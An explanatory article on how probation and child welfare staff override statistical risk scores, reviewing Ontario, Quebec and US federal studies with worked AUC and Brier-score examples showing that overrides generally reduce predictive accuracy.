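# Human overrides of statistical risk scores in recidivism and child welfare tools, and their effect on accuracy

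## What is an override of a risk score, and how is its effect on accuracy measured?

A risk tool is a fixed set of scored items whose total estimates how likely a person or family is to have a stated outcome. Probation and prison services use these tools to estimate the chance of recidivism, which is a new offence after the assessment. Researchers count recidivism by rearrest, reconviction or return to custody. Child welfare agencies use the tools to estimate whether a family will come to their notice again for maltreatment. The total puts each case in a category such as low, moderate or high, called the original level. Most agencies let staff change this level, and an override is the recorded decision to do so. The resulting level is the final level. An override that raises the level is an uprating, and one that lowers it is a downrating.

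The sociologist Ernest Burgess built one of the earliest of these tools for the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess scored 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Many current tools add up points in much the same way, including the Level of Service tools in prisons and probation, California's Family Risk Assessment in child welfare, and the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use.

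### From score to supervision

Hall, a hypothetical man of 41, has just begun a term of federal supervised release. His probation officer scores him on the PCRA's 15 items, following the procedure described in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020). Hall gets 5 points for criminal history, 1 for employment and education, 1 for drugs and alcohol, 1 for his social networks and none for his attitudes, for a total of 8 out of a possible 18. On the PCRA, 0 to 5 points is low, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high, so Hall's original level is low/moderate.

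The officer has also heard from a neighbour that Hall has been threatening a former business partner, but she finds no item for this on the form. She proposes an override to moderate and writes a justification, which a supervisory officer reviews and approves, as federal policy requires. Hall's final level is now moderate, which might mean two meetings a month instead of one, plus home visits. His score is still 8, and the file records both his original and final levels, so a researcher can later compare each with what Hall went on to do.

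Hall's override is discretionary, meaning that it rests on one practitioner's judgement of one case. A policy override rests on agency rules that require or allow a change for certain types of case. Cohen and colleagues describe a federal list of four types: people convicted of sexual offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with signs of severe mental illness, and young people with extensive criminal histories.

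Agencies differ in how much choice such rules leave. OC Probation's *Juvenile Risk/Needs Assessment and Reassessment* (2025), a county procedure, requires an override to High when the perpetrator lives with the victim, unless a more senior officer approves a lower classification. It also allows discretionary overrides for "special circumstances" if the officer documents the facts. Oregon's administrative rules describe overrides as a way to account for risk factors that the tools may not include, and base them either on changeable features of the person's situation or on written agency policy. If policy overrides predict badly, the fault lies with the rule, which the officer may have had no choice but to apply. Only discretionary overrides test the practitioner's judgement, so a study that pools the two kinds cannot separate the effect of that judgement from the effect of the rules.

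Some tools recommend an action instead of a risk level. For example, a pretrial agency may use a matrix that combines a defendant's risk score with the charge to recommend a form of release or supervision. A recorded departure from that recommendation is also an override. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, expects some departures in any such system and advises agencies to monitor them.

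Unlike an override, ignoring a recommendation leaves no record. Hall's officer could have visited him every week and left his file at low/moderate. She could also have scored a few items generously to bring his total to 10. Cohen and colleagues warn that a ban on overrides might encourage both practices. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that staff follow the tool.

Some overrides are made for reasons other than risk. For example, some federal officers explained an upward override by citing location monitoring or the collection of fines, which concern workload. Testing whether such an override predicts rearrest judges it by a standard the officer was not trying to meet.

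### The broken leg

Psychologists have compared human with statistical prediction at least since Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), where "clinical" means any informal judgement by a specialist. Recht summarises two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. William Grove and colleagues found in 2000 that mechanical rules were clearly more accurate in 46% of 136 predictions, roughly equal in 48% and clearly worse in under 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reported in 2006 that 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinicians. For a long time, the evidence on risk assessment in particular was weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none of the existing systematic reviews had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement, that two thirds of the underlying studies dated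 from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. Viljoen and a team published a preregistered meta-analysis of direct comparisons in 2025, and structured tools again did better, according to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which the recommendations of a US pretrial tool misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own.

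None of this tests overrides directly, because an officer who overrides has already seen the score and departs from it only in some cases. A direct test compares the accuracy of the score alone with its accuracy after the officer's changes.

Recht derives why statistical prediction tends to beat human judgment. Everyone with the same recorded facts forms one group, and q is the share of them who reoffend. A forecaster who has only those facts must give the whole group a single probability, p. The Brier score penalizes the forecast by the squared gap between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a new offence and 0 for none. The average penalty is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. So if the human and the statistical tool have the same data, and only average performance counts, neither can do better than forecasting the group's true rate. A table of past rates comes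 close to that rate as long as the future resembles the past.

An override can improve on a risk score when the person making it has information the formula lacks. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the forecast to near zero. A probation officer might likewise know that a man with a high score has since become physically incapacitated. No formula can include a weight for every such fact, because each one is too rare in past data for anyone to estimate its effect. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) similarly argues that people keep a central role in high-stakes prediction, despite their poor record against formulas, because they often have information that the algorithm's data do not include. Recht also notes that statistical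 rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades. Someone who works with the current caseload may notice the loss of accuracy years before the agency revises the tool.

Meehl accepted that people can spot real exceptions to a formula, such as a broken leg, but he wanted them to keep count. He proposed collecting all the cases that a clinician had called different and counting how many turned out as the clinician predicted. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in the journal *Science* in 1989 that, in such counts, people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it almost settles the outcome, but neither is true of a neighbour's story about threats. *Man and machine* describes a similar weakness in judges, who gave too much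 weight to striking information in research on bail. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves.

Suppose that 20% of people rated low/moderate reoffend and 40% of people rated moderate do. If an officer moves a group of people from low/moderate to moderate, their forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the Brier score, this improves accuracy only if their reoffending rate is above 30%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The officer's reason for an override may be true, and may even raise the risk a little, without the override improving accuracy. If the people she moves reoffend at 20%, like everyone else at their original level, the overrides make the forecasts less accurate.

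### Counting errors in ten cases

Most studies of overrides measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome had a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten cases below are invented and include Hall, who had no new arrest in the two years after his assessment.

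| Case | Score | Original level | Final level | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Low | Low | No |
| B | 3 | Low | Low | No |
| C | 4 | Low | Low | No |
| D | 5 | Low | Low | Yes |
| E | 7 | Low/moderate | Low/moderate | No |
| F (Hall) | 8 | Low/moderate | **Moderate** | No |
| G | 9 | Low/moderate | Low/moderate | Yes |
| H | 10 | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| I | 11 | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
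| J | 14 | High | High | Yes |

Four of the ten had a new arrest, so the base rate (the share of all cases with the outcome) is 40%. Pairing each of those four with each of the other six gives 24 pairs. On the original levels, D ties with A, B and C and ranks below the rest, for 1.5 points. G ranks above three people and ties with two, for 4 points. I ranks above five and ties with H, for 5.5, and J ranks above all six, for 6. The total is 17, and 17 divided by 24 gives an AUC of 0.71.

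Hall's override changes two pairs. Person G used to tie with him and now ranks below him, and Person I used to rank above him and now ties. Each change lowers the total by half a point, so the AUC falls to 16/24, or 0.67. If Hall had been arrested again, the same override would have raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.76.

The raw scores have an AUC of 0.83, higher than either set of levels. Sorting people into four bands discards information, and in this example it reduces accuracy more than the override does. A fair test therefore compares the final level with the original level, because comparing final levels with raw scores would wrongly attribute the loss from banding to staff.

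Counting errors requires a cutoff. If moderate and high levels count as predictions of arrest, the original levels produce one false positive (H, who was flagged but not arrested) and two false negatives (D and G, who were arrested but not flagged). The override adds Hall as a second false positive and does not change the false negatives.

The share of flagged people who reoffend depends on the base rate. The original levels flag half of those who reoffend and a sixth of those who do not. At a base rate of 40%, two out of three flagged people therefore reoffend, but at 10% only one in four does. Upratings are also hard to get right when the outcome is rare, because most of the people an officer might raise to a higher level would not reoffend. In the federal caseload that Cohen and colleagues studied, 18.9% of people were arrested again within two years.

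The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely the rate a tool attaches to a score or level matches the actual rate. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* gives the example of a score of 6 that corresponds to a 60% risk, because 60% of the people with that score in the tool's validation study reoffended. If only 30% of them reoffend in another county, and the rate for every other score also halves, the tool may still rank people just as well, but every risk it states will be double the actual rate.

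Overrides can also worsen calibration. In the table, one of the three people originally at low/moderate had a new arrest, as did one of the two at moderate. After Hall's move from low/moderate to moderate, the rates are one in two at low/moderate and one in three at moderate, so the lower level now has the higher rate. Ten cases are far too few to prove anything, but overrides can change the rates in a large caseload in the same way. Research often leaves out calibration. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 validation studies in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* and found that most reported only an AUC, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies.

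### Overridden cases and whole caseloads

Researchers can compute the AUC for everyone or only for people with overrides, and the choice has a large effect on the result. Cohen and colleagues examined 259,571 people under federal supervision, of whom 10.6% had an override. Among those with overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 on the original levels to 0.56 on the final levels. The drop for the whole caseload must be much smaller. The AUC compares each person who had a new arrest with each person who did not, and the published figures show that about 8% of the first group and 11% of the second had an override. About 81% of the pairs therefore contain no overridden case, so overrides cannot affect them. In about 18%, one person has an override. Both people have one in less than 1% of the pairs, and the published comparison uses only those.

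A study that uses the whole caseload may therefore find almost no effect on accuracy even if the overrides are poor. Cohen and colleagues summarise a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio in which staff overrode the score in 7% of cases and the fall in predictive validity was not statistically significant.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 90 of 100 people keep their original risk levels. Of these, 50 are at low, and 5 of them reoffend; 40 are at moderate, and 16 of them reoffend. Staff move the other ten to high. Five come from low, and 2 of them reoffend; five come from low/moderate, a level between low and moderate, and 4 of them reoffend. The staff have chosen well, since six of the ten reoffend. But because all ten now share one level, the AUC among them drops from 0.71 to 0.50, while the AUC across all 100 people rises from 0.68 to 0.74.

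An AUC for overridden cases alone therefore measures how well the final levels rank those people against one another, not whether staff were right to rank them above everyone else. This matters most for policy overrides that move a whole class of people to the top level. Federal officers moved 93% of the people with a sexual-offence policy override to the high level, and the AUC within that group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. That fall was almost inevitable with nearly everyone at one level, however dangerous the group was.

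## What happened when staff overrode the Level of Service Inventory?

Canadian researchers have compared original and final risk levels on the Level of Service Inventory in Ontario and Quebec. In both provinces, overrides made the ratings worse at predicting recidivism overall. The only partial exception is new sexual offences, which the final level sometimes predicted slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin.

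### How the inventory works

The psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed the inventory in the early 1980s. *The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, by Vose, Cullen and Smith, describes how staff use the LSI-R, the revised version from the 1990s. A trained practitioner interviews the person for 45 minutes to an hour and then scores 54 items in ten domains. Criminal history and education/employment have ten items each, and alcohol and drug problems have nine. The rest cover finances, family, housing, leisure, companions, emotional health and attitudes. Some items are yes/no questions, and each yes adds a point. For the others, the practitioner rates the person's situation from 0 (very unsatisfactory) to 3 (satisfactory), and a rating of 0 or 1 adds a point.

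A total score of 0 to 13 is low risk, 14 to 23 low/moderate, 24 to 33 moderate, 34 to 40 moderate/high, and 41 or more high. An override from low/moderate to moderate is equivalent to adding between one and ten points, depending on the person's original score. For someone with 14 points, it is equivalent to adding ten, the maximum for the criminal history section.

Ontario has its own version, the LSI-OR. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) is a later version for adults that adds a section for planning treatment. Both use 43 items in eight domains to calculate one of five risk levels, from very low to very high. They are so similar that researchers have published Ontario results under both names.

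Practitioners using the LS/CMI first score the offender and record matters that do not count towards the total, such as a history of sexual assault or mental illness. They then decide whether to override the result.

The inventory's designers allowed for overrides from the start. They presented the first version as an aid to decisions, gave professional judgement the last word, and advised agencies to monitor how staff used it. Researchers describe a narrower role for overrides in the current versions. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023) notes that the LS/CMI gives statistical assessment priority over clinical judgement but lets practitioners change the category "under certain circumstances". *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent and colleagues, 2022), a study of the youth version, says the override is for "exceptional cases".

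*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) describes one such case, a person whose offending seems to stem from something the form has no item for. This matters less for the Level of Service tools than for tools that score only a person's past. Most LSI-R items describe circumstances that can change, so if someone loses a job or starts drinking again, the practitioner can rescore the form instead of overriding it.

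Some other tools use structured professional judgement, in which the assessor considers each risk factor on a list and then decides on a risk level without adding up points. Orton and colleagues cite several studies in which these ratings predicted recidivism, including a meta-analysis in an unpublished doctoral dissertation. It is harder for an override to improve accuracy, because the level it changes already predicts recidivism.

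There is good evidence that the score predicts recidivism. Vose and colleagues reviewed 47 studies from 1982 to 2008, and nearly all found that people with higher total scores reoffended more. The relationship was statistically significant in 81.4% of cases. But only one of the studies tested the Ontario version. The review also covers total scores, whereas agencies act on the final risk level.

### Ontario

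*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences with about 24,500 others, using records from a 2004 cohort in Ontario's correctional system. The table shows how well the total score predicted recidivism in the sexual-offence group. The numbers of people are approximate and were calculated from the published rates.

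| New offence | Share who reoffended | Number of people | AUC of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 44.1% | 840 | 0.77 |
| Violent | 12.3% | 235 | 0.74 |
| Sexual | 3.7% | 71 | 0.74 |

The last AUC is based on only 71 people, so its margin of error is about 0.07 in either direction. Even so, the score predicted recidivism about as well in this group as among everyone else. These results do not support the view, which staff may have held, that a general tool is unsuitable for people convicted of sexual offences.

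Staff overrode about 35% of the risk levels in the sexual-offence group, compared with about 15% in the rest of the sample, and most of the changes raised the level. Wormith and colleagues found that the overrides reduced accuracy, particularly in the sexual-offence group, where staff raised levels too much. They also found that staff had based changes on characteristics unrelated to risk.

Orton and colleagues studied a larger Ontario database of 40,539 people. Staff had overridden the risk level for 15.4% of them, a high rate for a step meant for exceptional cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised the level. In general, the final levels predicted recidivism less well than the original levels or the total score.

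Laura Orton first analysed these data in a master's thesis, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory-Ontario Revision* (2014), which breaks down the results by type of offence and compares how strongly the original and final risk levels correlate with later recidivism.

| Offence group | Share of sample | Any, violent or non-violent recidivism | Sexual recidivism |
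|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 53.0% | Original level predicted better | Final level slightly better, not significant |
| Sexual | 3.3% | Original level predicted better | Final level slightly better, not significant |
| Non-violent | 43.7% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The non-violent group contains about 17,700 people, so an effect large enough to matter would probably have shown up. The lack of a visible effect does not mean that staff judged those cases well, because they may have changed too few risk levels to affect the overall result.

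The sexual-offence group had the highest rate of upratings, higher than the other two groups combined. But it contains only about 1,340 people, and staff made about 5,900 upratings in total. Even if staff had uprated everyone in that group, more than three quarters of the upratings would have gone to people convicted of other offences. Similarly, in the 2004 cohort, about 3,700 of the roughly 4,400 overrides concerned people in the larger group. A better rule for sexual offences would therefore not affect most of Ontario's overrides.

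Orton's thesis also compares the characteristics that predicted an override with those that predicted recidivism, and finds discrepancies. Some difference is desirable because overrides are meant to add what the score leaves out, but much of what Ontario staff responded to apparently did not predict recidivism.

The use of overrides also varied by gender and race. This gives agencies a reason to check whether people with the same score end up at different levels, though it does not by itself prove bias, because the groups may differ in the offences that prompt staff to make a change. Overriding women's scores calls for further caution because Orton found that the score predicted non-violent recidivism better for women than for men, which leaves an override less room to improve on it.

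### Quebec

Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied the LS/CMI in Quebec, where practice was very different from Ontario's. Staff overrode the risk level for 237 of 3,646 people (6.5%, less than half the Ontario rate), lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93. The AUC was still lower after the overrides than before.

Quebec staff used the override sparingly and more often in the person's favour, and accuracy still fell. This makes it harder to attribute the Ontario findings entirely to a habit of raising levels. But with only a single AUC for all 237 changes, it is unclear whether the upratings or the downratings reduced accuracy, and one group may have been accurate.

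In *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, the tool's publisher, MHS, lists Guay and Parent's work among studies that favour statistical tools over unstructured professional judgement. But Quebec's practitioners knew the score before they overrode it, so the study did not test unstructured judgement.

### How many independent results are there?

There are fewer independent results than publications. Orton's thesis and the 2021 article use the same 40,539 people, so they count as one test. Wormith and colleagues also compared Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people in Ontario, but they reused the 2004 cohort, so this is not a second sample. Their comparison does help show whether the tool works equally well for both groups.

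It is harder to tell whether the two Ontario databases contain different people. The larger one does not appear to be the 2004 cohort with more people added, because its sexual-offence group has only about 1,340 people, while the 2004 cohort's had 1,905. The two studies may have defined the group differently, though, and some people could appear in both. Even without any overlap, the data come from one correctional system, with the same tool and probably much the same training and office habits. Ontario is best treated as one setting that researchers have studied twice, and Quebec as a second.

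J. Stephen Wormith co-wrote both Ontario articles and supervised Orton's thesis. Orton and colleagues disclose that he received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. Findings that favour the score over the practitioner are good for the product, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in it would be valuable. The Quebec result helps because Wormith was not one of its authors.

Newer research has added little on this question. Frechette and Lussier studied LS/CMI overrides among convicted adults, and Parent and colleagues studied overrides of the youth version. Most recent work is about the score rather than overrides. MHS's *Level of Service Suite*, a selective list of validity studies, includes research published between 2022 and 2026 from Quebec, Denmark, France, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere, but none of those studies' titles mentions overrides. The only override study on the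 list is the 2012 article by Wormith and colleagues.

### How large is the loss?

With 40,539 people, even a fall of 0.01 in the AUC would easily be statistically significant, so significance is a poor guide to whether the loss matters. The proportion of cases that staff changed is more informative. The AUC compares pairs of people, one who reoffended and one who did not. As in the federal caseload, overrides left most of these pairs untouched, about 72% in Ontario and 87% in Quebec if both groups were equally likely to have an override.

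Suppose 1,000 people fall into five risk levels of 100, 200, 250, 200 and 250 people, from lowest to highest, and 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 70% of them reoffend. The AUC of these levels is 0.74, close to that of the Ontario scores. Staff then move 150 people from the lower four levels to higher ones, which is roughly the Ontario override rate.

| Whom staff raise, and how far | Number of the 150 who reoffend | AUC afterwards |
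|---|---|---|
| Only people who will reoffend, by one level | 150 | 0.80 |
| A random selection, by one level | 54 | 0.73 |
| Only people who will not reoffend, by one level | 0 | 0.69 |
| A random selection, straight to the top level | 54 | 0.68 |

Moving people up one level at random reduces accuracy by only about 0.01. Even if staff were wrong about every person, the loss would be about 0.05. For a caseload like Ontario's, the loss is probably no more than a few hundredths, unless staff often moved people up several levels. It could be considerably larger in the sexual-offence group, where staff overrode about a third of the levels.

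In this example, overrides can lower the AUC even when staff choose slightly better than chance, so a lower AUC does not prove that they choose worse than chance. Random choices lower it because they move people above others who are just as likely or more likely to reoffend. To keep the AUC at 0.74 with one-level upratings, staff would need to pick a group in which about 65 of the 150 reoffend, compared with 54 in a random selection.

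## What happened when US federal probation officers overrode their risk tool?

US federal probation officers changed the PCRA risk level of about one person in ten, almost always by raising it. People whose level was raised were later rearrested at about the same rate as others with the same original level, and far less often than people whose scores put them at the higher level. The two federal studies of these overrides draw on the same records, so they amount to one large test. The published figures also suggest that discretionary overrides contained a little useful information, which is easy to miss in the main results.

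### The tool and the override policy

In *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal courts' central agency, says it built its own tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), because commercial tools such as the LS/CMI were expensive and had been developed with data from outside the federal system. Of the PCRA's 15 items, six cover criminal history, including prior arrests, violent offences, conduct in prison and age. Three cover education and work, two drugs and alcohol, three family and friends, and one the person's attitude to supervision. Serin, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2016) note in *Using a Multi-level Risk Assessment To Inform Case Planning and Risk Management* that criminal history accounts for half of the 18 points, and that only one item in the original version dealt specifically with violence.

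The four risk levels run from low (0 to 5 points) to high (13 or more). When the Administrative Office first developed the tool, its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. Under federal policy, both policy-based and discretionary overrides should be relatively rare.

The rule for sexual offences, one of the four policy grounds, was unusual. During the years the two studies cover, federal policy recommended that officers start people convicted of these offences at the high level, investigate how dangerous they were, and then lower the level of anyone who did not belong there. Both studies use the level from the first assessment, so many of the high levels they test were meant as temporary precautions. Neither study reports how many people officers later moved back down.

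### Rearrest at the same original level

In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) followed 58,524 people for a year after their first PCRA assessment. Officers had overridden 9.4% of the tool's risk levels, and 2% of those overrides lowered the level. The researchers wanted to know whether people moved from low to high risk, for example, reoffended at a rate closer to that of other people at low risk or other people at high risk.

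The table gives the share of each group with a new arrest within 12 months, with the number of people in brackets.

| Original level | No override | Raised one level | Raised two levels | Raised three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% (17,881) | 3.6% (928) | 4.8% (358) | 4.2% (1,272) |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% (21,593) | 12.6% (787) | 10.8% (1,157) | – |
| Moderate | 21.0% (10,197) | 21.0% (907) | – | – |
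| High | 32.0% (3,350) | – | – | – |

The rates hardly change along each row. Among people who scored low, those whom officers moved to high had a rate of 4.2%, compared with 4.0% for those who stayed at low. People who scored high had a rate of 32.0%.

Across the whole table, about 520 of the 5,409 people whose risk levels officers raised had a new arrest. Based on the rates for people without overrides, the expected number would have been about 505 at their original levels and about 1,410 at their final levels.

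Overrides came closest to being justified for the 787 people moved from low/moderate to moderate, whose rate was 12.6%. Under the Brier score, moving them would have improved the forecast only if their rate had been above about 16%, the midpoint between the two levels.

Neither study reports the AUC for the whole caseload, but it can be calculated from these figures. It is 0.70 for the original levels and 0.67 for the final levels. The drop is noticeable given that officers changed fewer than one level in ten, and it reflects how far they moved people. More than half of the upratings were to high from low, low/moderate or moderate.

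Violent arrests followed the same pattern. Among people originally rated low risk, 0.6% of those moved to high risk had a violent arrest, the same share as among those without an override. But 0.6% of the 1,272 people moved is only about eight people. The figures also combine every type of override, so they cannot show whether overrides for persistent violence were more accurate than the rest.

The main comparison calls for caution for two reasons. Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests among people whose risk level officers raised. The comparison also treats everyone at the same level as equally risky, although the low level includes both people with 0 points and people with 5. If officers tended to raise people with the lower scores in each level, equal arrest rates would mean that they had noticed a risk the score missed. Checking this requires comparing people with similar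 scores, which the later study makes possible.

### The larger study

In their 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues extended the sample to July 2017 and followed people for two years. The new sample covers the same 94 districts and all of the earlier period, so it probably includes most of the same people. Cohen and his co-author Christopher Lowenkamp both worked for the Administrative Office, which had hired Lowenkamp to develop the PCRA. They had a professional interest in the tool, though the agency, unlike a commercial publisher, does not depend on sales of it.

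Officers overrode the tool for 27,480 (10.6%) of the 259,571 people in the study. They lowered the risk level of only about 250 people, including 33 of the roughly 22,000 who had scored high. After the overrides, 62% of the people whose levels changed were classified as high risk. Yet 15.0% of the people with overrides were arrested again within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole caseload.

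| Type of override | People | New arrest within two years | AUC, original levels | AUC, final levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sexual offence | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other grounds | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Each AUC covers only the people with that type of override. The AUC fell most for sexual-offence overrides and least for overrides on the other policy grounds. Of the people whom officers moved to high risk on those other grounds, 28.5% had a new arrest, compared with 13.8% of those moved to high risk because of a sexual offence.

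Many overrides recorded as discretionary were made on policy grounds, so they are an imperfect measure of individual judgement. In the 2016 study, Cohen and colleagues searched the officers' written explanations and found that officers had cited a policy ground, such as mental illness, for 45% of these overrides, which they then moved to the policy categories. The 2020 study kept the officers' labels, even though 36% of its discretionary overrides belonged under policy. This is why policy overrides make up two thirds of the total in the first study and about half in the second.

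### Officers' reasons

The researchers could classify the reasons for 11,502 discretionary overrides in the 2020 study. An officer could give more than one.

| Reason | Share of classified discretionary overrides |
|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% |
| Mental health | 14.2% |
| Noncompliance | 12.4% |
| Violent history or tendency | 12.4% |
| History of sexual offending | 9.8% |
| Criminal history | 9.6% |
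| New to supervision | 9.5% |
| Location monitoring | 8.9% |

More than half of the reasons officers gave for overrides concerned something the PCRA already scores, so in those cases officers counted the same fact twice. Being new to supervision is also a weak reason to override a first assessment, since it applies to most people at that stage.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers thought the tool gave too little weight to a severe addiction or a long record. That may sometimes be true, since two people can get the same points for drug use when one has a far more serious problem. The researchers also noticed that officers wrote long accounts of people's mental health when they could have chosen the policy ground for it. They took this as a sign that officers felt a checkbox limited their professional judgement.

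Neither study reports arrest rates for each override reason, so it is unknown whether overrides based on new information, such as a recent threat, predicted arrests better than overrides that repeated an item on the form.

### Who had overrides

White people made up 35.2% of the caseload but 54.2% of the people with overrides. Black people made up 34.5% of the caseload and 24.7% of those with overrides, and Hispanic people made up 24.1% and 14.1%. These shares imply that officers overrode the risk levels of about 16% of white people, 8% of Black people and 6% of Hispanic people.

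Sexual-offence overrides account for most of the difference, because 68.1% of the people who had one were white. The rates of discretionary overrides were closer, at about 6%, 5% and 4%. Nearly all of these were upratings, so officers raised white people's levels more often than other people's. But these rates are not adjusted for risk score. Someone already rated high cannot be raised, so a group with more people at that level will have fewer upratings even if officers treat everyone alike.

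### Where the loss of accuracy comes from

We can use the published arrest rates to reconstruct the fall in AUC from 0.67 to 0.56 among all overridden people. The counts of new arrests below are approximate because the rates are rounded.

| Level | Original: people | Original: new arrests | Final: people | Final: new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 894 (7.0%) | 175 | 17 (9.7%) |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 1,768 (18.7%) | 5,503 | 413 (7.5%) |
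| Moderate | 5,229 | 1,459 (27.9%) | 4,801 | 811 (16.9%) |
| High | 33 | 6 (18.2%) | 17,001 | 2,873 (16.9%) |

About 4,100 of these people had a new arrest and 23,400 did not, which makes roughly 96 million pairs with one person from each group. On the original levels, the person with the arrest had the higher level in 51.5% of pairs, the two tied in 30.8%, and the order was wrong in 17.7%. Adding half of the ties to the correct pairs gives 0.67.

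With the final risk levels, only 32.1% of pairs were in the right order. Ties rose to 47.8% and wrong orders to 20.1%, which gives an AUC of 0.56. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from ties. Officers rated so many people high risk that in 42% of all pairs, both people were at that level.

Before the overrides, people rated moderate risk had four times the arrest rate of people rated low risk. After the overrides, people rated moderate and people rated high had the same arrest rate, 16.9%. Officers had erased a useful distinction among these people, though they had rarely reversed it.

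### The matched comparison

Cohen and colleagues used propensity score matching to compare people with and without overrides. They estimated each person's chance of having an override from the five PCRA section scores, age, sex, race and district. They then paired people who had an override with people who had almost the same estimated chance but no override. They found matches for 92% of the overridden group, and the matched groups had nearly identical average scores (6.49 and 6.46). They did not match on offence because doing so would have excluded many of the people convicted of sexual offences.

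The researchers then used logistic regression to compare people with and without overrides at the same supervision level. The odds of a new arrest (the chance of an arrest divided by the chance of none) were about 60% lower for people with overrides. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the officers' belief that these people were higher risk did not match their later behavior.

The 60% figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the regression seems to use overridden people's final risk levels rather than their original ones. In the sexual-offence analysis, the researchers merged the low and low/moderate levels because almost nobody with a sexual-offence override remained at low. They would have had little reason to do this if they had used the original levels, since 5,596 of these people started at low. The regression's estimated arrest rates for all overridden people also closely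 follow the rates at their final levels.

Among people classified as high risk, the regression compares those who scored 13 or more with those whom officers moved up from much lower scores. The second group would have fewer arrests even if officers had chosen people at random within each original risk level. Based on the arrest rates of matched people without overrides, random choice would have produced a rate of about 17% among those moved to high. The actual rate was 16.9%, compared with nearly 40% for matched people who scored high.

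Matching had made the groups similar in score, but comparing them at the same final level undid this. This also explains much of the flatter rise in arrests across the final levels, which the study presents as further evidence against overrides. The results show that a final level of "high" meant something quite different after an override than when it came from the score, but they do not show that officers singled out people who were safer than others with the same score.

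A fairer test compares people with the same original risk level. The regression results allow rough estimates of the arrest rates for matched people without overrides, which can be compared with the published rates for people with overrides.

| Original level | All overrides: matched people | All overrides: overridden people | Discretionary: matched people | Discretionary: overridden people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
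| Low | 6% | 7.0% | 7% | 7.4% |
| Low/moderate | 18% | 18.7% | 17% | 20.6% |
| Moderate | 29% | 27.9% | 27% | 29.3% |

People with overrides were rearrested about as often as similar people without them, so the large gap in the regression disappears. This agrees with the 2016 result and addresses the concern that officers might have been choosing people with unusually low scores within each level. The estimates could be off by a point or two, and the columns for overridden people include the 6% to 8% who had no match.

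Discretionary overrides look slightly better. The people officers chose had a higher arrest rate at each original level, most clearly at low/moderate, where it was 20.6% compared with about 17%. The officers seem to have known something the score did not capture. But moving the low/moderate group to moderate would have improved the forecast only if their arrest rate had been above about 22%. Officers moved nearly a third of them to high, which would have required a rate of about 27%.

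The sexual-offence overrides show no similar sign of useful information. Among people originally classified as moderate risk, 25.0% of those with such an override had a new arrest, compared with about 31% of their matches. However, the outcome measured was any arrest, and a rule about sexual offences may be aimed at a much rarer kind of crime.

### What changed afterwards

In 2017, the federal system began introducing PCRA 2.0, which adds a separate assessment of violence. Serin and colleagues wrote that officers had been overriding the risk levels of people with persistently violent histories because the original PCRA did not properly assess violence. The violence assessment has ten scored items, and the factors they tested for it include past planning of violence, use of a weapon and gang membership.

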